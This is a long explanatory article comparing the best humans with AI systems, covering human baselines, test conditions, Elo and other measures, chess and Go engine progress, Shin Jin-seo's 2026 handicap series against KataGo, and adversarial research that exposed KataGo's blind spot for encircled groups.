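# The best humans and the best AI systems: how they compare, and whether AI will pull far ahead

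## How a best human and a best AI system are compared

For decades researchers have tested computer programs against people, at first mostly at board games such as backgammon, chess and Go, and more recently at reading, mathematics, programming, forecasting and scientific research. The older programs usually did only one thing. Much of the recent evidence concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, work through problems and operate software. When researchers compare such a system with the best human (the top performer at a task, or a group of top performers), they may be asking whether the system has passed the best human, or how large its lead is or could become.

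If we know only that an AI system has passed the best human, we know very little about the size of its lead. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, as Canaan, Salge and colleagues recount in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a review of contests between people and game-playing programs. A year earlier Kasparov had beaten a previous version 4–2. The machine had now passed the best human, at least over six games, but if Kasparov had won just one of the games he lost, he would have taken the match by the same score. Deep Blue may have been a good deal stronger than Kasparov, or it may have been equally strong and lucky. The result also couldn't show how strong chess programs would later become.

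### Which humans?

A human baseline is the human performance that researchers compare an AI system against. It can come from an average person, a skilled professional, a champion, a team of experts, or an expert who uses AI tools, and this choice often determines whether the AI system outperforms the baseline.

SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English language understanding, shows what can go wrong when the human baseline doesn't come from experts. By 2023 the leading systems beat that baseline on six of the ten tests, and people had begun to speak of superhuman performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) found that the humans were mostly online crowdworkers, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one of the reading tests. On several tests the human score came from a random 100 questions, while the systems answered the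 full set. The systems may still be good at reading, but these comparisons don't show how they would have done against careful experts with a reason to try hard.

Even a very good player can be the wrong baseline. In 2018 OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, beat semi-professionals in the 99th percentile of players, then lost to professionals at the year's biggest tournament. The earlier win showed that the system had passed nearly everybody, but not that it had passed the best players. It did that in April 2019, when it beat the world champions.

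Comparing medals can lead to the same mistake. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly exam of six hard problems for school students. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores for their models. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus described that score as a 45-way tie for 27th place. Twenty-six teenagers had scored higher, and no research mathematician had taken the exam.

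Some baselines combine several experts. For *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. Humans and models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best attempt on each counted. This composite expert is harder to beat than any one of the 24, because no single person had to be the best at all eight problems. However, only a handful of experts attempted each problem, and better researchers may well exist.

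Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Such a ban is hard to enforce on the open internet. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used as its baseline the five fastest people to solve each of a series of online mathematics puzzles published between May 2025 and April 2026, and says that some of them may have had AI help. If so, it compares AI with people using AI. That is worth studying, but it answers a different question, because an AI system can beat an expert working alone and still lose to the same expert with an AI assistant, which would mean the person still adds something.

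### Under what conditions?

Time limits alone can decide a result. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web search on Korean topics, four native speakers divided 60 questions among themselves, with one attempt and up to 30 minutes for each question. They ran out of time on 44 without giving an answer. The score therefore measures only what one person can find in half an hour, and the paper acknowledges that people with more time, colleagues or specialised tools might do much better.

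*MentisOculi* (2026) tested people on a set of visual puzzles and afterwards applied different time limits, counting a human answer as correct only if it came within the limit. Google's Gemini 3 scored higher than people held to 5 seconds and lower than people held to 10, so the choice of limit determined whether the model or the people came out ahead.

The ranking of AI systems against each other depends on time as well. In the one-hour scientific tasks of *ScienceIDE* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook it at about 31 minutes and finished ahead, 67.1% to 63.1%, at roughly twice the cost per task. (These curves come from hour-long runs. A system that knew it had only ten minutes might have worked differently.)

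The comparison also depends on what each side can see and use. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in private matches when it could see all visible parts of the map at once. The developers then made it move a camera around the map, as a human player must, and it lost a live match to one of the two. One match is weak evidence that the camera caused the loss, but the change made the comparison fairer.

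A language model's results can also depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn tried Anthropic's Opus 5.0 in a harness that made it think longer between experiments. It then reached the same results with less computing time, by a factor of about 1.38, though the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

The number of attempts strongly affects the comparison. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If it can also recognise its correct answer, it can submit that one and appear almost certain to solve the problem. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, compares this to several students working separately, then meeting to choose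 the best solution and submitting only that one, which human contestants are not allowed to do.

The comparison also depends on whether an AI system's best run or its average run counts. Riehl writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on the 2025 olympiad problems, failed to produce one completely correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that the same model solved one problem when the best of four attempts counts. The method of counting may explain the difference, because an average over several attempts can fall short of full marks on every problem even when one attempt was perfect.

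A comparison can also be unfair to the AI system. The human solvers on Project Euler could submit repeated guesses to an automatic checker with no explicit penalty. *TasteVal* compared the best human attempt on each problem with a model's average over six runs, so any model that leads there does so despite a disadvantage.

The *TasteVal* comparison favoured the humans much more, because their runs cost far more. Both sides had the same budget of 40 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work. But an average expert run cost $9,123, including salary, about thirty times the $282 for an average run by Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study. With equal spending, the model would probably have done even better.

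Few announcements give all of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people formed the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between their test and the model's. Developers must also justify using a human figure that is not the average and is a different kind of statistic from the model's. Even a full statement needs someone to check it. In an announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that its olympiad model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. The olympiad's president, whom Riehl quotes, said that his organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the absence of human help.

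Canaan and colleagues think a completely fair contest between a human and an AI system is impossible. They list ways the two sides can differ, including what they perceive, how they act, how much they have practised, what reference material they have, and whether they get tired or afraid. Equalising everything, they argue, would require building an artificial flesh-and-blood human. This is a strong argument against their target, the idea that victory at one game shows general human-level intelligence. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower question of who performs better at a task under stated conditions. If a program performs well partly because it never tires, someone who wants the task done has no reason to discount that advantage.

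### How to measure the lead

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they compute from game results. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0 and each player's expected score is ½. For a player who is 400 points behind, d is −400, the power of ten is 10^1, and the expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. Over 100 games, that is about 9 points, which could come from 9 wins or 18 draws. For a player 700 points behind, the power of ten is 10^1.75, or about 56, and the expected score is 1/57, or about 1.7%.

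Each additional 400 points of rating lead multiplies the ratio between the two sides' expected scores by ten. An 800-point lead is therefore twice a 400-point lead in rating, but the expected score ratio is 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. A writer who calls one lead "twice as big" as another should say whether they mean the rating or the expected score ratio.

The formula can also convert a match score into a rating lead. Deep Blue's 58% score in 1997 implies a lead of about 58 points, and Kasparov's 67% in 1996 implies a lead of about 120 for him, but six games are far too few to trust either number. Very large leads are hard to measure even in a long match. A player rated 700 points lower would average about 1.7 points in 100 games, and one rated 900 points lower about 0.6, so it takes hundreds of games to tell the two leads apart. Ratings are also valid only within the pool of players whose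 results produced them.

Close games give more information about the size of a lead than an unbroken run of wins, so a handicap can help to measure it. A handicap is an advantage for the weaker side, such as extra stones in Go or a missing piece for the stronger player in chess. The players increase it until the games come out roughly even, and its size then measures the lead.

Forecasting needs a different scale, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. Even a perfect forecaster scores above zero when chance decides part of the outcome, and that score is called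 the irreducible error.

Persuasion experiments usually measure effects in percentage points. If 30% of one group supports a policy and 40% of a comparable group does so after a conversation with an AI system, the effect is 10 percentage points. In relative terms, this is an increase of a third, which sounds larger. For longer work, some researchers use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

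A lead on one of these scales cannot be converted into a lead on another. An Elo lead has no fixed upper limit, a Brier score cannot fall below zero, and a persuader can win over only people who do not already agree. A lead of 400 Elo points and a lead of 10 percentage points are both large in their own settings, but it makes no sense to ask which is larger.

Even within one experiment, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same runs in two ways. Their compute multiplier is the experts' processor time divided by the time a model needs to match their result, so a model that takes 20 hours when the experts took 40 has a multiplier of 2. Their performance multiplier compares final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1. Opus 5.5 got 2.30 on compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and 1.14 on score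 (1.01 to 1.31). Both figures put it ahead of the experts, but its lead looks much larger on compute. The two results are consistent if progress slows late in a run, because a small gain in score then takes many hours of computing. The choice of measure also affects how fast the models seem to improve, with a doubling time of 3.0 months since December 2025 on compute and 14.6 months on score.

The intervals matter as much as the point estimates. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a compute multiplier of 1.72, with an interval from 0.75 to 3.70. Because that interval includes 1, the result is parity, meaning performance statistically indistinguishable from the human baseline.

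A test with a maximum score, or ceiling, can't measure a lead beyond that score. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* reports that two AI systems scored 42 out of 42 on the July 2026 olympiad. A system that barely solved the sixth problem would get the same 42 as one that could have solved twenty harder problems. The paper tries to estimate ability from how rare such a score is among people, which it puts at about one American in eight million, but adds that the true figure could be higher.

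Open-ended scoring does not fully remove the difficulty. Once a model beats the experts' best score, a compute multiplier taken directly against them measures only how soon it reached that score, not how much it improved afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an intermediate model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human units using models that they can measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion ratio between two such reference points varied up to ninefold across tasks, so they estimate it separately for each task. They calculated the 2.30 for Opus 5.5 this way. As AI systems move further ahead, more of the measured lead over the best human will have to come from comparisons between AI systems.

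## Chess and Go: seventy years of playing strength

Chess programs surpassed the best human players about twenty years ago. No human can seriously compete with them now, so nearly all the current evidence about their strength comes from games between programs. But chess and Go also have records from earlier decades, and these are the only records that follow AI from beginner level to far beyond the human champion.

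### Chess: 49 years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts an Elo rating of 800 as beginner level. The Bernstein program of 1957, the first that could play a complete game, seems to have played at about that level. The highest human rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. In 2006 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against each other, rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above every human rating before or since. Computers therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. By July 2020 the top program on the Swedish list was rated 3558.

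The starting date is uncertain. AI Impacts took it from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find the source of his numbers. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, dates the 800 rating to 1956, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The end date depends on whether it is set by Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 or by ratings, which AI Impacts uses. On any of these dates, the crossing took between four and six decades.

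Chess programs seem to have kept improving at about the same rate after reaching the human champion's level. On Moravec's chart, they rose from 800 to over 2700 points in 41 years, or about 46 points a year. On the Swedish list, they gained 656 points in the 14 years after 2006, or about 47 a year. The two scales are not quite the same, and the later gain was uneven, with half of it coming by September 2008, but running out of humans to beat clearly did not slow the programs down.

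### How far ahead are chess engines now?

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop, and version 19 came out in September 2026. Pohl (2026), who runs a well-known series of engine tests, rated it 3905 in his list of 27 November and rated a newer development version 3920. If 3905 were on the same scale as Carlsen's 2882, the lead would be 1,023 points, and Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in 360 games.

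Pohl's engine ratings are not on the same scale as human ratings. He chose the number 3905 himself as a fixed point for the rest of his list, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist. Game results determine only the differences between ratings, so if Pohl added 500 points to every engine's rating, his list would predict the same results.

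Other lists therefore rate the same program differently. Pohl rates Stockfish 18 at 3875. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it at 4093 in Fischer random chess and 3829 in Chess324, two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. A headline about an engine "above 4000" may well come from the Fischer random rating.

Connecting an engine rating list to human ratings requires games between engines and humans. The Swedish testers did this in 2000. The last major match was in 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost to a program on an ordinary desktop computer. Since then, comparisons between the best engines and the best humans have relied on a long chain of games between engines, and each step in the chain can exaggerate rating differences.

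There is some evidence that it does. Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, uses this rule of thumb to convert a rating on the main list of the testing group CCRL into a rating from FIDE, the international chess federation:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

The two scales agree at 2800, and above that the rule reduces every lead by 30%. In the same discussion, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, cites his own matches in support of a discount of about this size. Engine lists rated Komodo about 300 points above the versions of Rybka that he had earlier played against grandmasters, but it performed only about 200 points better against grandmasters. He suggests this is because a weaker human steers towards openings that usually end in a draw, while engine testers assign openings at random.

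Kaufman also describes a match between Rybka and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who was then rated near 2600. Benjamin had White in all eight games, drew two and lost the other six. That score corresponds to a rating deficit of about 340 points. Allowing for White's advantage, Kaufman puts Rybka at nearly 3000 on the human scale. He adds that the result depended heavily on the openings he had prepared for the program, and that a top player could probably draw some games against an engine that lacked them.

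Under the rule of thumb, an engine rated 3800 on the CCRL list would be rated 3500 on the human scale. A player rated 2882 should then score about 2.8% against it, instead of the 0.5% that the raw ratings imply. The rule is based on little data, all from weaker engines, so even 2.8% is a guess. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman describes two engine lists that agree near 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points at the level of strong amateurs, because their operators calculate the ratings with different software.

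It seems safe to say that the best chess engines lead the best humans by several hundred Elo points, but usually not to claim more than that. For example, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, put Stockfish 16 about 700 points above Carlsen and convert this into a 99.9% chance that the engine wins a game. But the Elo formula gives Carlsen 1.7% of the points, or 17 in 1,000 games, and because a draw is worth half a point, he could draw more than thirty of those games.

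When Stockfish's developers released version 11, they estimated that the program, running on a four-core processor, would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of his thinking time. A time handicap is easier to picture than a rating, but nobody has tested this estimate in a match.

### Go: from AlphaGo to two stones

Go took longer than chess. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and thinks that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The 1987 date relies on informed guesses, partly because early programs rarely played in human tournaments. Programs then took at least another 30 years to pass the best human.

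In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 without a handicap. In May 2017 a newer version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. By October DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Grace points out that the October version was better than Ke as long as the May version had more than an 11% chance of beating him in each game.

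*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5135 and the human champion, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, a rating of 3800. Taken literally, a lead this large means that Shin would score about one point in 2,200 games against the program. But Go ratings have the same problem as chess ratings, and AlphaGo Zero never played enough humans to test that prediction.

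A handicap match gives a more direct measure. In July 2026 the Korea Baduk Association marked the tenth anniversary of Lee's match with three games between Shin, still the world's top-ranked player, and KataGo, an open-source program that observers consider the strongest available. Shin chose to start each game with two stones on the board, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought humans could not win an even game and that three stones would favour him.

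Shin lost the first game, on 17 July. KataGo's second move was so unusual that Shin thought it may have lost the program a point, but it also made a month of his preparation useless. He still had a large lead in the middle of the game. Then he tried to split KataGo's stones, miscalculated, lost five stones in a corner and resigned after 245 moves, nearly 29 points behind.

Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. He had steered the opening into a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that professionals had learned from AlphaGo. It settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate the position. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how the program then spent nearly five hours narrowing the gap. It recovered about 14 of the 18 points it trailed by. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With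 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program with two stones in practice.

The third game, on 21 July, was his best. He avoided fighting, built territory and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and the broadcast's estimate of his winning chances never fell below 95%.

Some headlines, such as IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, left out the handicap. A reader who saw only that headline could think that a human had retaken the lead in Go. The article explains the two-stone handicap and quotes Shin as saying that an even game is currently impossible to win. Shin showed that KataGo's lead was about two stones under the conditions of this series.

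That is still a surprise, since many experts would have counted a single win for Shin as a success and some analysts thought he might need a six-stone handicap, the Korea Times reports. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top professional, said that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have struggled even with three stones.

But three games is a small sample. If Shin's true chance of winning each game were only 30%, he would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin himself said after the series that he could not confidently claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

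The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for his moves, or about two minutes each in a 290-move game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that the organisers did not let it compute during Shin's turns. It would probably have been stronger with equal time. Shin also noticed that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A program designed to give handicaps might set more traps, and Shin might need a third stone against it.

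### Where the strength came from

A traditional chess program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It gives the position at the end of each sequence of moves a score, called an evaluation. It then works backwards, assuming each side always picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Every further step multiplies the number of positions, so a computer twice as fast sees only slightly further ahead.

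*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) cites early experiments on the chess machine Belle to explain why ratings climbed steadily while computers improved exponentially. If each extra step of search depth needs six times as much computing and adds the same number of rating points, a computer 36 times as fast gains two steps and one 216 times as fast gains three. The rating then grows with the logarithm of computing power, rising by a fixed number of points per doubling.

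Several estimates of that number exist:

| Game and comparison | Points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Chess: Stockfish running at different speeds | about 99 |
| Chess: the best programs from 1956 to 1997 | about 82 |
| Go: different programs since 1990 | about 74 |
| Hex: training runs, before they level off | about 150 |

The Stockfish figure comes from a formula in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which sets the rating gain at 142.987 times the natural logarithm of the speed-up. It is the cleanest of the four because only the speed changes. The second figure is a rough calculation from Moravec's chart, which shows a gain of 1,900 points as the number of lines that machines could search grew ten-millionfold. Moravec attributes part of that gain to good programming ideas, so computing alone gave less than 82 points per doubling. The Go figure comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially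 More) Computing Power*, which found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Newer Go programs also had better methods, and differences in computing power explain only 49% of the variation in strength. The Hex figure, from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), is for computing used to train a program rather than computing used during play, as in the other three.

Better evaluation was the other main source of strength. For decades programmers wrote the rules for evaluating positions by hand, assigning points for things like a rook or a safe king. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without needing any human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to choose better moves than the network would alone. The network then trains on the search's choices and the results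 of the games, which makes the next round of games stronger.

Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020. The gain was 130 Elo points (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*), which by the formula above was worth as much as making the old program 2.5 times as fast. In version 16.1 they removed the last of the handwritten evaluation. They trained Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero.

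Gains per doubling can't stay constant forever. In the Hex experiments, which used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, strength rose by 500 points for each tenfold increase in training, then stopped rising because the programs had reached perfect play. Each step up in board size widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points and multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven.

Nobody knows at what level playing strength in chess or Go would stop rising. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) reports that its program reached a plateau, with further training expected to add tens of points at most. But the program was still roughly 400 points below the top of the range that the paper gives for Stockfish 13, an engine from several years earlier. The plateau therefore came from that particular way of training, and the paper proposes larger networks and more search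 as ways past it.

Progress among the top chess engines has slowed somewhat. Stockfish gained 94 points on Pohl's list between version 16 in June 2023 and version 19 in September 2026, or about 30 a year, compared with 47 a year on the Swedish list after 2006. Pohl keeps the hardware fixed, so his figure excludes any gains from faster computers. Stockfish's developers announced gains totalling as much as 136 points for versions 17, 18 and 19. They report the largest gain they measured, while Pohl uses long games, in which even the weaker engine makes few mistakes.

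### Draws and perfect play

Players who make few mistakes draw many of their games, which keeps their ratings close. Schröder (2025), in *AI Rating List*, ran a 3,000-game match between Leela and Stockfish 17.1. Leela won 520 games, lost 354 and drew 2,126. It won almost 60% of the games that had a winner, but scored only 52.8% overall, a lead of about 20 rating points.

Testers try to reduce the number of draws by using openings that give one side an advantage. Each pair of engines plays the same opening twice, once from each side, and the stronger engine should win more often from the better side and avoid losing more often from the worse one. Even so, 63.4% of the 39,000 games on Pohl's list were draws. Black won only 41 games, and White won the rest. These openings expose small differences in strength that would almost vanish in games from the normal starting position, which is another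 reason one tester's rating points are not equivalent to another's.

Perfect play limits how high chess ratings can go. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a perfect player never loses, but it cannot beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. An engine that draws 60% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest scores 30%, which puts it about 147 rating points behind. An engine that draws 90% scores 45% and is only about 35 points behind. The best engines could therefore be quite close to the highest possible rating, but we cannot tell how close from their games against each other.

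Chess is a finite game, so performance must have a ceiling, but nobody can calculate where it is. AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no particular upper bound.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines may be able to keep gaining rating points over many more orders of magnitude of computing, while their win rate against humans can hardly rise any further. The human champion scores 1.7% against an engine rated 700 points higher and less than 0.2% against one rated 1,100 points higher. The second engine has a huge lead over the first, but the champion loses nearly every game to either. For the same reason, an engine running on a phone can now beat any human.

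### The best humans got better too

The best human players have also improved. Ratings don't reflect most of this improvement because they measure players against each other. If all the top players improve equally, their ratings stay the same. Researchers therefore compare human moves with the choices of a strong engine.

Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 players over 65. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level often know by heart, and everything after move 60. The top players improved fairly steadily throughout. Juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong engines, home computers and the internet arrived at about the same time. The researchers found no further jump after AlphaZero, though they had expected one.

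Top players chose the engine's top-ranked move more often in years when the best engine was stronger, with a correlation of 0.75 overall and 0.18 for the oldest group. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because almost anything that grew between 1985 and 2021 would correlate with it. Some of the improvement could also come from preparing at home with an engine, which often extends well beyond move ten.

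The evidence from Go is better. Bilalić and colleagues review work by Choi and others, who found that professionals' move quality hardly changed until a strong open-source program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players improved the most. Bilalić and colleagues also review a natural experiment in which Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it much harder to argue that Go players were getting better anyway.

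It also fits the series against KataGo. Shin won the second game with an opening that humans learned from AlphaGo. The best human in 2026 has trained partly with AI, so comparing programs with him understates their lead over the unaided players of 2016.

### Applying this to other tasks

Chess and Go show that the best humans can play far below what is possible, even in games that thousands of talented people have studied for centuries. Until programs surpassed the champions, it was reasonable to guess that the champions were already close to perfect play.

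The two games are much weaker evidence about how soon, or how far, AI will pull ahead elsewhere. Both have exact rules and a clear result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every one. A scientist or a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and even then the answer may be disputed. AlphaZero started from random moves, but language models learn first from human writing, so there is no particular reason to expect their progress to follow the same timeline of 49 years or the same rate of 47 points per year.

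AlphaGo Zero's rating implies that Shin would hardly ever win an even game against it, yet he won a series against KataGo with a two-stone head start. These results are compatible because a small advantage on each move adds up to an almost certain win over a long game, but a head start of two stones, or 18 points, can still cancel it. At other tasks, too, an AI system might beat the best human almost every time with work that is only slightly better.

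## Games where the machine's advantage shrinks or fails

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in 2026. A few years earlier Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a version of the same program after giving it a nine-stone head start. Pelrine is much weaker than Shin, but he had learned a trick from another program, and KataGo failed to counter it.

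### Beating KataGo with bad Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Like AlphaZero, KataGo uses a neural network to guide its search and learned by playing against itself. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program considers before it plays.

The attacking program, called an adversary, learned in nearly the same way as KataGo, but it always played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own side's moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had access to the network's outputs but not its internals. The researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, then switched to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

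The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game. This worked 99.9% of the time. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new adversary found a much deeper problem. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

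Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to this adversary. With 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of its games. More search reduced its losses slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

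The adversary beats KataGo, but it is terrible at Go and amateurs beat it easily. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because they always give the higher-rated player the better chance of winning.

Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without computer help. The Financial Times places him one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, and Wang and colleagues report that he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, he slowly built a ring around KataGo's stones while playing moves in the corners as a distraction. Pelrine said a human opponent would have easily spotted the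 encirclement.

Other people have since used the trick against several other strong Go programs, so the weakness isn't peculiar to KataGo. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up research, KataGo's developer blames self-play. Ring-shaped groups rarely appear when a program plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over. There are also a huge number of variations, depending on things like the ring's size and contents.

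### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on ring positions. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack to the training, and the researchers trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The researchers also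 found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture in time.

For the second defence, the researchers ran a nine-round arms race, training an attacker and then a defender against it in each round. The final defender handled all the earlier attackers well but lost 42% of its games against the last one, even at 65,536 visits. The arms race did provide some protection against a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

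The third defence used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

This suggests that it is easy to defend against a known attack but much harder to defend against a new one. But the newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether the attack would still have worked against the KataGo that Shin played in July 2026.

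### Fortresses

Engines also misjudge some positions without anybody setting a trap. In a chess fortress, the weaker side has blocked every way in, so the opponent's extra pieces are useless. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has far more material but can't make progress, while Black moves the king back and forth. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White.

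Stockfish favours the side with extra pieces because that side usually wins. To find by calculation that a blocked position is a draw, it must look ahead until the fifty-move rule applies. This rule allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A human only has to notice that nothing can get through. Leela Chess Zero, which relies more on its neural network, does no better in these positions.

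A commenter on the article points out that programmers know several ways to detect fortresses, but Stockfish's developers haven't made it a priority. They test every change in a long series of games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The same commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a version that fixed the problem but was slightly weaker overall, so the developers could probably remove this weakness if they were willing to win slightly fewer games.

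### Chess without a queen

Some people argue that a superhuman chess engine would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. If the engine is rated 3500, each missing pawn lowers its rating by 200 points, and a queen is worth about ten pawns, then the engine should play like a 1500-rated amateur without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily.

In *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, a player rated about 1300 describes beating Stockfish when it played without a queen. Stockfish picks its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. Without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so this method gives little preference to the moves a human would find most difficult. The player guessed that an engine trained for such games would do far better.

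Contributors to Leela Chess Zero have since built such engines, and the guess was correct. Their programs avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. (Kaufman, the grandmaster whose rating comparisons appeared earlier, runs these programs on his home computers and is the source of many of the results below.)

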